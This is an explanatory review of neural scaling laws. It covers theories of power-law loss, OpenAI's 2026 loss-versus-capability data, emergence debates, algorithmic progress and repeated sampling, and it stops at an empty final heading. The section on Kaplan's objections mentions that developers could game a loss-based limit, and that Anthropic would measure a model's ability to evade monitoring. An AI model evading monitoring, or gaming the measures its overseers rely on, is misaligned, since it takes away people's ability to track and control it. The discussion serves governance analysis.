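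The share of random changes that helped grew with model size, so scale made guessing easier. But the same method scored close to zero at every size when Gan and Isola applied it to models without pretraining, and it did not help a pretrained model with 100 million parameters. Random guessing succeeded only after gradient descent had found a good starting point. The gains also levelled off with more guesses, and Gan and Isola suggest that much further improvement may again require a structured search.

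### Why the loss might follow a power law

The leading theories of the power law start with the structure of the data. If scaling worked by trying more possibilities, the best explanation would presumably depend on the number of tries.

*Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2022) starts from the idea that real data vary in fewer ways than their format allows. A photograph may have a million pixels, but photographs of a turning cup differ mainly in the cup's angle. Such data lie on a surface called a manifold, whose dimension, d, is the number of independent ways the data can vary. *Neural Scaling Laws by Data Manifold Dimensions* (Liu, 2023) explains that a trained network uses most of its parameters to divide this surface into pieces and handle each one separately.

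With N parameters, the width of each piece shrinks as N^(−1/d). If the network draws a straight line or flat plane through each piece, its error is proportional to the square of the width. The usual measures of loss grow with the square of the error, so

L ∝ N^(−4/d)

Doubling the number of parameters halves the loss if the dimension d is 4 but barely changes it if d is 100. The exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured would correspond to a dimension of about 53. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) objects that a sequence of separate tokens has no obvious manifold. It reports power laws even for networks that learn to predict random walks on a graph (a set of points joined by lines).

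Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that knowledge comes in separate pieces, or quanta, which a network learns in order of how often they are useful. Let the k-th most common piece be needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)). This is a version of Zipf's law, which describes how a few words account for much of any text while most words are rare. After the network has learned the n most common pieces, the remaining loss comes from all the others, whose frequencies add up to about

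L − E ∝ n^(−α)

where E is the loss that no network can remove. If each piece takes up a fixed number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N, and the loss above E falls as N^(−α). Gradient descent would naturally learn the common pieces first, because they affect more of the training batches.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the same reasoning to data. A rare piece has to appear a certain number of times before a network can learn it, and rereading the same text does not add new examples. The number of pieces learned then grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the loss above E falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The exponent should therefore be smaller for data than for parameters. But the fits by Kaplan and colleagues and the corrected Chinchilla formula both have a slightly larger exponent for data, so this simple version does not match the best-known measurements.

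Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, derives both accounts from one model of how data points link into clusters. Under some conditions the data form many separate tasks of different sizes, and under others one large manifold dominates. Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, looks at the network instead of the data. Language models have to represent many more features than a layer has units, so the features interfere with each other, and the resulting loss is inversely proportional to the layer's width.

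The most exact prediction so far comes from *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, which uses two measurements of a text. The link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^(−β). Uncertainty about the next token also falls towards its minimum as a reader sees more earlier tokens, and the remaining excess shrinks as n^(−γ). In a sample of D tokens, random noise hides any link weaker than about 1/√D. A model can therefore learn to use tokens up to a distance of about D^(1/(2β)), which gives

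L − E ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

This formula has no constants fitted to the loss curve. It closely matched the results of training small GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models on children's stories and Wikipedia articles. On this account, more text lowers the loss because it reveals weaker and more distant connections between words.

None of these theories involves enumeration, but they do not explain why training succeeds. They assume that the network learns what its size and data allow. The theory based on language statistics, for example, assumes that the model learns quickly from the tokens within its reach, and its developers expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks.

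A power law alone would not rule out blind guessing, which can also produce one. In the round bowl from earlier, the loss of the best of n random guesses shrinks as n^(−2/d), where d is the number of parameters. With a billion parameters, halving the loss would take about 10^150,000,000 times as many guesses, and that factor grows with the size of the network. Under the compute law that Kaplan and colleagues measured, halving the loss takes only about a million times the compute.

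## Does lower prediction error bring reliable new abilities?

Most people care about scaling laws only because they expect models with lower loss to be able to do more. For this reason, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the weak scaling hypothesis uninteresting by itself. Until late 2026, outsiders had little data from the leading companies for comparing loss with ability. That November, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described which abilities had appeared at which loss.

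### From prediction to understanding

Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, which is equivalent to training a predictor. The equivalence comes from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. A compressor saves space by giving short codes to likely things and long codes to unlikely ones. The best code uses about −log₂ p bits for a token that the predictor gave probability p, and the loss is the average of this quantity. A model with a loss of 0.99 nats per token could compress a million tokens to about 179 kilobytes, and one with a loss of 0.76 could compress them to about 137. Anyone with a copy of the model could recover the original text exactly.

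As in Gwern's example of English text, a model first reduces its prediction error by learning superficial regularities, which in program code are spelling and punctuation. Further reductions come from tracking the names the programmer has defined, and eventually from inferring what the program is for. A model that can reliably complete an unfinished sorting function has, in some sense, learned how to sort.

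Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find a gap in this argument. Statistical learning theory links good predictions on unseen data to simplicity, and researchers then assume that the simplest predictor must contain a simulation of whatever produced the data. But simplicity in these theorems means, roughly, how few different datasets a class of models can fit, and a predictor can be simple in that sense without simulating anything.

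Lower loss does not even guarantee more correct answers. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions by choosing the option they think more likely. The first always gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, so it is never wrong, and its loss is 0.51 nats. The second gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 nine times out of ten and 0.01 the rest of the time. It gets a tenth of the questions wrong, yet its loss is only 0.47 nats, because loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) mentions January 2026 work by Google DeepMind researchers showing that the model with the lower perplexity is not automatically the better one. How closely loss tracks ability in practice therefore has to be measured.

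### What OpenAI published

OpenAI tested every model on the same held-out text, taken from its own source code. KIberblick lists the losses and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them. The third column gives each loss as a perplexity.

| Model | Loss, in nats per token | Perplexity | What arrived, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
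| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful written-out reasoning, the starting point for reasoning models |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.2 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Breakthrough results on open mathematical problems |
| Forecast | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further abilities that change the field, not yet known |

Soon after OpenAI moved to the model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems began appearing one after another in a thread on the company's messaging system. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027.

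These are small changes in loss for such large changes in ability, but their size is hard to judge without knowing how low the loss could go, which Pachocki acknowledges nobody knows. If the lowest possible loss for OpenAI's code were 0.3, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about a quarter of the avoidable loss, or about half if it were 0.6.

The measurements may also be unreliable. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change OpenAI made with GPT-4o in how it splits text into tokens. If the new tokens were 10 per cent longer on average, a model that predicted the text equally well would have a loss per token about 10 per cent higher, which could hide real progress. OpenAI also admits that it tested on a small amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape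 of the curve is an artefact, partly because recent models have trained more heavily on code.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) offers some reassurance on the last point. Ivanov measured the losses of open-weight models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses correlated strongly. However, OpenAI may train on code in ways that the developers of open-weight models do not.

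Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, writes that each drop in loss "bought new skills". The data support only the weaker claim that the drops and the skills came in the same order. OpenAI's recent models also had far more reinforcement learning than GPT-3.5, and users gave them far more compute for each answer. Lower loss, reinforcement learning, compute per answer, or some combination of them could have produced the results in mathematics.

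### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The belief that scale produces new abilities without warning dates mainly from 2022, when Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Rushing and Gomez-Lavin reproduce examples in which Google's language model LaMDA learned to argue logically and to understand sports and figures of speech. They consider the definition too broad because nearly every human ability would meet it, including speech, which children develop only after several years. They prefer two criteria from a 2023 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues: the ability must jump from almost nothing to near its maximum, and the timing of the jump must be hard to predict.

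Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the sharpness was mostly a product of how researchers kept score. Suppose that an answer has 20 tokens, that a test gives credit only if all of them are right, and that the model gets each one right with probability p. Its chance of getting credit is then

p²⁰

When p is 0.80, the model gets about 1 per cent of the answers right. At 0.90 it gets 12 per cent, at 0.95 it gets 36 per cent, and at 0.99 it gets 82 per cent. A researcher with 50 test questions would probably record a score of zero for the model at 0.80 and conclude that it lacked the ability, although it was getting four tokens in five right.

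In arithmetic tests of OpenAI's GPT models, the team replaced all-or-nothing accuracy with the number of tokens that would have to change to correct the answer, and the sudden jumps disappeared. The team also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough measure. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin conclude that researchers should use several measures and preferably record their predictions in advance, but they do not think the result refutes every claim of emergence.

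For many purposes, the all-or-nothing score is the right one. A program with one wrong line may not run, and one false step invalidates a proof. A user who needs a working program will see a sudden improvement even if the underlying skill grew smoothly. Individual abilities also remain hard to predict. Gadre and colleagues, who studied training past the Chinchilla ratio, could predict a model's average error over a set of tasks from its loss, but an average can change smoothly while scores on individual tasks jump at different times.

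The argument over unpredictability remains open, though the one over sharpness is largely settled, at least for tasks like arithmetic. When OpenAI published its chart, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, responded that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Two months earlier, Pachocki (2026) had made a similar point in *An Alien Mind*, describing large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise OpenAI, even though its researchers work hard to make testable predictions.

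### Could the strong hypothesis turn out to be false?

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that unpredictability is a serious problem for the strong hypothesis, because a scientific claim should rule something out. The weak hypothesis does, since it would be false if the loss stopped falling. But if new abilities are unpredictable by definition, the strong hypothesis rules out very little. Its supporters can count any new ability as a success and, if none appears, answer that the next model may have one.

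They compare the strong scaling hypothesis with cognitive science, where some researchers also think that abilities emerge from many simple units working together. These researchers start with an ability that people certainly have, such as language, and propose an explanation for it. Their explanation competes with rival ones, and any of them could turn out to be wrong. The strong scaling hypothesis instead starts with the simple units and predicts that new abilities will emerge, without specifying which ones.

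Pachocki's forecast is more specific than the hypothesis because it gives a range of loss, 0.68 to 0.70, but it does not name the new abilities it predicts. According to KIberblick, he does not know what they will be and thinks that perhaps nobody is testing for them today. If a model reached 0.68 and no new abilities were found, he could reply that the right test did not exist yet. The test text is also private, so outsiders would have to rely on OpenAI to learn that a model had entered the range. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's objection therefore applies to the forecast almost unchanged.

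A developer could answer the objection by publishing a list of tasks before a training run, with the score it expects on each at a given loss. Someone would still have to choose the tasks, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin doubt that researchers know how to do this well. Psychologists can design tests based on a rough understanding of how human abilities develop and what they are for, but nobody has a comparable account of AI systems. A test of an AI system may therefore measure something other than the intended ability.

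Their argument implies that a model's successes support the strong hypothesis less than they seem to, because almost any pattern of successes would have fitted it. The hypothesis may still be true, and it may still be a useful guide to investment. OpenAI acted on something like it and got models that solve open problems.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

One version of the hypothesis does make a clear prediction, namely that two models with the same loss will be about equally capable. To test it, researchers need a single score for capability. The usual one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that it relies on item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In its common form, the expected score of a model with ability θ on a benchmark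 of difficulty d is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. By fitting all the abilities and difficulties together, statisticians can place models on one scale even if no two of them took the same set of tests.

Anthropic uses its own version of the index. Oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the scores that Anthropic published in December 2026 for four OpenAI models, along with their approximate losses:

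| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting code, but o3's capability score is 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which taught o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. On a smaller scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

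Finished models with equal loss can therefore differ in ability. The table suggests that loss may still matter, since neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 has a loss 0.028 lower and a score 10 points higher. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, suggests that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around it lets it apply the knowledge to a task. On this account, a lower loss raises what later training can achieve but doesn't determine how much of that a developer will achieve.

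Loss and ability diverged most between 2023 and late 2025. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. In the same period, capability scores began to rise faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score on its index grew about 90 per cent faster than before. Companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning at roughly the same time.

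Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, warns against reading too much into such numbers, because AI capability has no scale with equal steps. One degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody has shown that the 10 points from 127 to 137 represent as much improvement as the 10 from 139 to 149. The objection doesn't change the order of the models, so o3 still ranks above GPT-4.5, but it weakens comparisons of the speed of progress, including Epoch AI's 90 per cent figure.

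### How much can improve while loss stays fixed?

Ivanov tried to put a number on this. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For each, he measured the loss of the base model, as it was after pretraining alone, with a correction for differences in tokens. He then fitted a formula of the form

ECI = a − b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date in years)

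The formula accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores. The constant c, the improvement per year among models with the same loss, was estimated at 6.9 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that progress (52 per cent) would have happened at a fixed loss.

Ivanov's result is the best available evidence that loss matters for the abilities of finished models, but is far from the only thing that does. One limit is that the release date stands in for everything that changed over those 18 months, from better reinforcement learning to longer answers. All 19 were reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the original jump to reasoning that separates o3 from GPT-4o. The figures also changed noticeably when Ivanov looked only at models from one company, though they stayed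 within the margin of error, and he is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' unpublished models.

The formula also answers part of Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's complaint. It predicts a new base model's overall score from its loss and release date, and testing the model could show that prediction to be wrong. But the formula cannot predict which tasks the model will be able to do.

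By Cotra and Denain's calculation, OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times faster in February 2026, but two capability indices, ECI and MCI, showed no matching change in their trends. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, offered a possible explanation on 5 December. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer.

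Suppose that one model improves greatly when it can reason for 100,000 tokens, while another has a lower loss but gains little from the extra length. They could get the same score on a test that lets both reason for as long as they like, and the second model's advantage would show only in short answers. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki writes that as pretraining improved, OpenAI's models became much smarter even without any written reasoning, which is consistent with this explanation. METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. Researchers could test the hypothesis by comparing the same models at several fixed answer lengths.

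### Why Kaplan does not want to rely on loss

Pachocki published the data to support his proposal that AI companies agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and stop at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to continue. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

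First, loss leaves out reinforcement learning, as the scores of GPT-4o and o3 illustrate. Second, according to oaoage, a developer can shift the loss by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text that contains one, because it gives the true token a probability of zero, but it could otherwise have any level of capability. A company could use less obvious tricks of this kind to keep a model's measured loss above a limit.

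The third drawback Kaplan gives is that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than further pretraining. Drawing on the same article, Lorica adds that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Ivanov estimates that a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, though his result may not hold for the leading companies.

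Kaplan also warns against comparing the two companies' losses directly, because each measured them on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable. Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### When is an ability reliable?

Capability scores usually measure how often a model succeeds, but a model that succeeds most of the time can still be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) measures how consistently models do things that people find easy. The benchmark has 544 questions, some with images, in 136 families of four close variants. The researchers asked 18 models each question more than once.

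The models answered almost every question correctly in at least one of several attempts. But their results varied substantially when the researchers repeated a question or changed it slightly. Most failures were on questions that the same model could answer at other times.

The lapses occurred mainly in basic visual perception, where extra reasoning helped only a little. OpenAI measured its loss on code, so the loss would not reflect this kind of weakness.

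Small lapses matter more as tasks get longer, which is also why models seemed to improve so suddenly on Schaeffer's 20-token answers. If a model gets each step right 97 per cent of the time, makes independent mistakes and never corrects them, it will complete four steps in a row 89 per cent of the time but 20 steps only 54 per cent. KIberblick gives an example from SWE-CoWork, a benchmark for programming agents that appeared in November 2026. The best agents passed almost two thirds of the individual tests but fully completed only 8 of the 101 tasks.

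METR measures progress by the length of task that an AI agent can complete half the time, where length is the time an expert would need. KIberblick reports that this length has been doubling about every 3.6 months. A 50 per cent success rate is a low standard for most work. If mistakes occurred at a constant rate, an agent that completed ten-hour tasks half the time would complete tasks of about nine minutes 99 per cent of the time. To complete ten-hour tasks 99 per cent of the time, it would have to be able to complete tasks about 69 times as long half the time. Reaching that level would take about another 22 months at the current pace.

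## How much of the progress comes from scale alone?

A given amount of training compute produces more ability each year, which would not happen if AI improved only by trying more possibilities. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both took about the same amount of training compute, but the newer one does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Researchers call such improvement algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better training data.

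### Holding performance fixed

The usual way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of performance and find out how far the compute needed to reach it has fallen. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better one with improved methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. From the scaling curve of its old methods, the company works out that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model. The efficiency gain is therefore

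10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3

The company only tripled its compute, but the new model is as good as if it had used ten times the original compute with the old methods. Researchers call the larger figure effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. Here, extra compute and better methods each contributed about a factor of three.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made the same kind of estimate for real models. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumed that

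S = k × ln C + b

S is a model's capability score and C is its training compute. The constant k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, the team used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of the same generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Compute alone could have raised the score that much only if ln C had risen by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, which means multiplying the compute by

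e^1.77 ≈ 6

The compute needed to reach a given score fell about sixfold each year. The leading models improved by about 0.55 points a year in total, so on these figures slightly more than half of the improvement would have happened without extra compute.

The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because k is uncertain. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold yearly gain and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from 1 (no gain) to 50. Estimates from other studies vary just as widely. A well-known estimate for 2012 to 2023 is threefold a year, while *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the yearly gain for 2023 to 2025 at 16 to 60 times. Epoch AI reviewed such work, and its best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

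### Why the estimates conflict

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available at the time. That is at most about ten times what Meta is thought to have used for Llama-3 70B in 2024. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude models' training compute have usually been too high.

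Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, attributing 80 to 90 per cent of the leading models' performance to compute. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and separated the effects of compute, release date and developer on scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Improvements shared across the industry made training 7.5 times more efficient over the period, while the compute used for the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold. Measured in factors of ten, compute contributed about 3.7 and shared improvements about 0.9.

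Their choice of starting point probably inflates this share. The best model in the first part of their data is Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released GPT-4, which was stronger and by most estimates took far more compute. If they had started from GPT-4, compute would have grown much less than 5,000-fold. Their data also end in March 2025, so they miss most of the period in which reinforcement learning drove progress.

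Efficiency matters much more for models that catch up with an existing level of ability. Mertens and colleagues report that, among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a low fixed score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold. One reason is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. The calculation leaves out the teacher's training compute, so part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from an earlier, larger training run. Distillation is also much less useful for building a model better than any existing teacher.

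### Better data or better models?

Very fast algorithmic progress is hard to reconcile with how little model designs seem to have changed. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart. If training efficiency had improved tenfold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold in that time, yet the two models have broadly similar designs. One possible explanation is that most of the gain came from data.

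Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this for the years 2019 to 2025. For each year they took a public collection of text and a published model recipe, including the network's design and training settings. They trained models with different combinations, such as an old recipe with new text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The oldest collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit. The newest came from a far larger part of the web, and its makers trained a classifier to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

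Patel and Han compared models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because the training text differed from model to model and comparing loss on it would not have been fair. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12.0 times more efficient and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. Adding a fixed effect for the recipe to a fixed effect for the data explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores, so the two gains were mostly independent. Multiplied together, they give a 44-fold gain over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

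That is well below the sixfold estimate, but the experiment covered only public methods and only pretraining. It was also tiny by current standards, since 10¹⁹ FLOP is a ten-millionth of 10²⁶. Small models benefit most from careful selection because they have little capacity to spare for unhelpful text. Large models can learn from lower-quality text, and strict selection could leave them with so little text that they have to train on it dozens of times. The benchmark scores were also noisy, and Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data could replace fresh text.

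They also warn that measuring efficiency undervalues the work on models, much of which made larger training runs possible. As runs grow, gradients can become uncontrollably large or vanish, and chips can run out of memory. A change that prevents these problems may save no compute in a small run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly points out that engineers have to keep inventing ways to divide work among more and faster chips just to keep the same share of them busy. An outsider would see more compute and no algorithmic progress, even though the extra compute would have been largely wasted without the new methods.

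### Methods that pay off only at scale

Some methods help more as compute grows, which makes it hard to separate their contribution from that of scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from small models, one at a time and together. All the improvements they tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient when combined, less than half the product of their separate gains.

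Much more of the gain appeared when they varied the amount of compute. As Epoch AI reads their curves, the Transformer was 6.3 times more efficient than the older LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The reason is that the Transformer's loss falls along a steeper power law. If the avoidable loss falls as C^(−α) with the old method and as C^(−β) with the new one, the efficiency gain grows as

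C^(β/α − 1)

The gain is the same at every scale if the two exponents are equal, and it grows with scale if β is larger, while both power laws hold. The Transformer is thus a good example of what Sutton's essay recommends, a general method that makes better use of growing computation.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and obtained a total gain of 3,360-fold. Two changes accounted for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale: the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and the switch from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and data to Chinchilla's. These figures depend on extending the LSTM curve across roughly five orders of magnitude in compute, because the largest LSTM in the study had about 20 million parameters. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have scaled better.

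The measured rate of progress can also depend on which old method researchers choose for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year as the models get larger, without any new invention. The same models' advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about twofold, so that comparison shows no progress.

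Davidson gives another invented example with the same design. Suppose a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A company that adopts it before increasing its compute will record a 1.1-fold gain from the new method and credit the rest to scale. If the company increases its compute first, it will record a 4-fold gain from the method. The final model is the same either way, so there is no single correct way to divide the gain between the method and the compute.

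Davidson doubts that this greatly distorts the figures AI companies use, because they probably compare each new model with a recent one. In the earlier example, the company could correct for the growth in compute by training its 2026 methods with only the 10²⁵ FLOP of 2025. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, the gain is a factor of 2.5 instead of 3.3. The true difference could be larger or smaller, and Davidson asks companies to publish measurements that would show it.

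### What changed in 2026?

The sharp fall in OpenAI's loss shows how hard it is to separate the effect of scale from other causes. Cotra and Denain, writing for METR with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026 and found that the rate of decline rose from about 0.022 a year to 0.156. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model, and each slope depends on only a handful of points. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training compute, which would help show whether OpenAI used more compute or used it better.

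In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that no new source of progress is needed to explain the break. OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger models. Its co-founder Greg Brockman then described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research arriving at once. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which was enough time for a very large training run, since outsiders usually expect one to take three or four months. On this account, OpenAI fixed its training problems, applied the research it had accumulated, and used computing power that had been available before there was a model that could benefit from it. gw does not claim to have proved this, but calls it the explanation to beat and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out.

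AI systems may also have sped up the research itself. The best evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on confidential information from the company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI doing research probably caused most of the increase. Readers cannot fully check this conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

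nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, suggests a simpler cause. OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company had sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have been later to use reinforcement learning on a large scale. This would make compute a larger part of the explanation, though a company also has to work out how to spend that compute on reinforcement learning.

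More data could help decide between these accounts. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, its loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone. If AI systems are making research faster, the loss could keep falling rapidly or fall even faster.

### Did ideas or compute do the work?

Most of the progress in recent years may have come from ideas rather than scale. Kaplan's account supports this, and so does Epoch AI's observation that capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute grew little. If so, a company with a fixed supply of chips could expect to keep improving its models quickly.

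On the other reading, the ideas depended on compute. A method that helps only in large models looks unpromising in a small test, and Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make such methods harder to discover as well as less useful. In the days of GPT-2, researchers could have thought of training a model to reason, but it would probably have been a waste of time because the model was so weak. The opposite problem is also common. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has seen many innovations that look good at small scale and fail at large scale.

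Kaplan's own position combines the two, since he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two are compatible because the compute used to train one model does not include the compute used for the many experiments from which its developers learned how to train it.

The second reading fits the period up to 2023 better, when the largest known gain came from an architecture whose advantage grew with scale. The first fits the years since better, when much of the improvement seems to have come from better data and reinforcement learning, though researchers know less about whether those gains depend on scale. Neither reading fits the enumeration picture, because better methods get more from the same compute, and researchers who spend compute on experiments use the results to decide what to try next.

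Historical data cannot show how far ideas would have taken AI without growing compute, because the two grew together. Epoch AI suggests studying how progress changes when researchers are short of compute, and running experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues at a much larger scale.

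## What do repeated attempts add to a trained model?

Developers can also use compute after training by giving a model the same problem many times and keeping an answer that passes a check. This method, called repeated sampling, is the closest modern AI comes to the monkey at the typewriter.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt at a problem has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is the same as in the monkey theorem:

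1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

Making k attempts multiplies the chance of success by at most k. A hundred attempts make success likely on a problem with a 1 per cent chance per attempt, but it remains very unlikely on one with a one-in-a-million chance. Training that raised the chance per attempt from one in a million to one in a hundred would help as much as making 10,000 times as many attempts.

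*The formula assumes independent attempts and a perfect way of recognising a correct answer*, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Researchers also have to estimate coverage from a limited number of attempts. If they have recorded n attempts at a problem, they calculate how often a random selection of k of them would include a correct one:

1 − (ways to choose k wrong attempts) / (ways to choose any k attempts)

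If one of ten attempts is correct, 126 of the 252 ways to choose five attempts contain only wrong ones, so the estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts is 50 per cent. If none is correct, the estimate is zero, but *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) warns that success may be rare rather than impossible. A model with a 3-in-10,000 chance of success per attempt has about a one-in-twenty chance of failing 10,000 times in a row.

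### The Large Language Monkeys experiments

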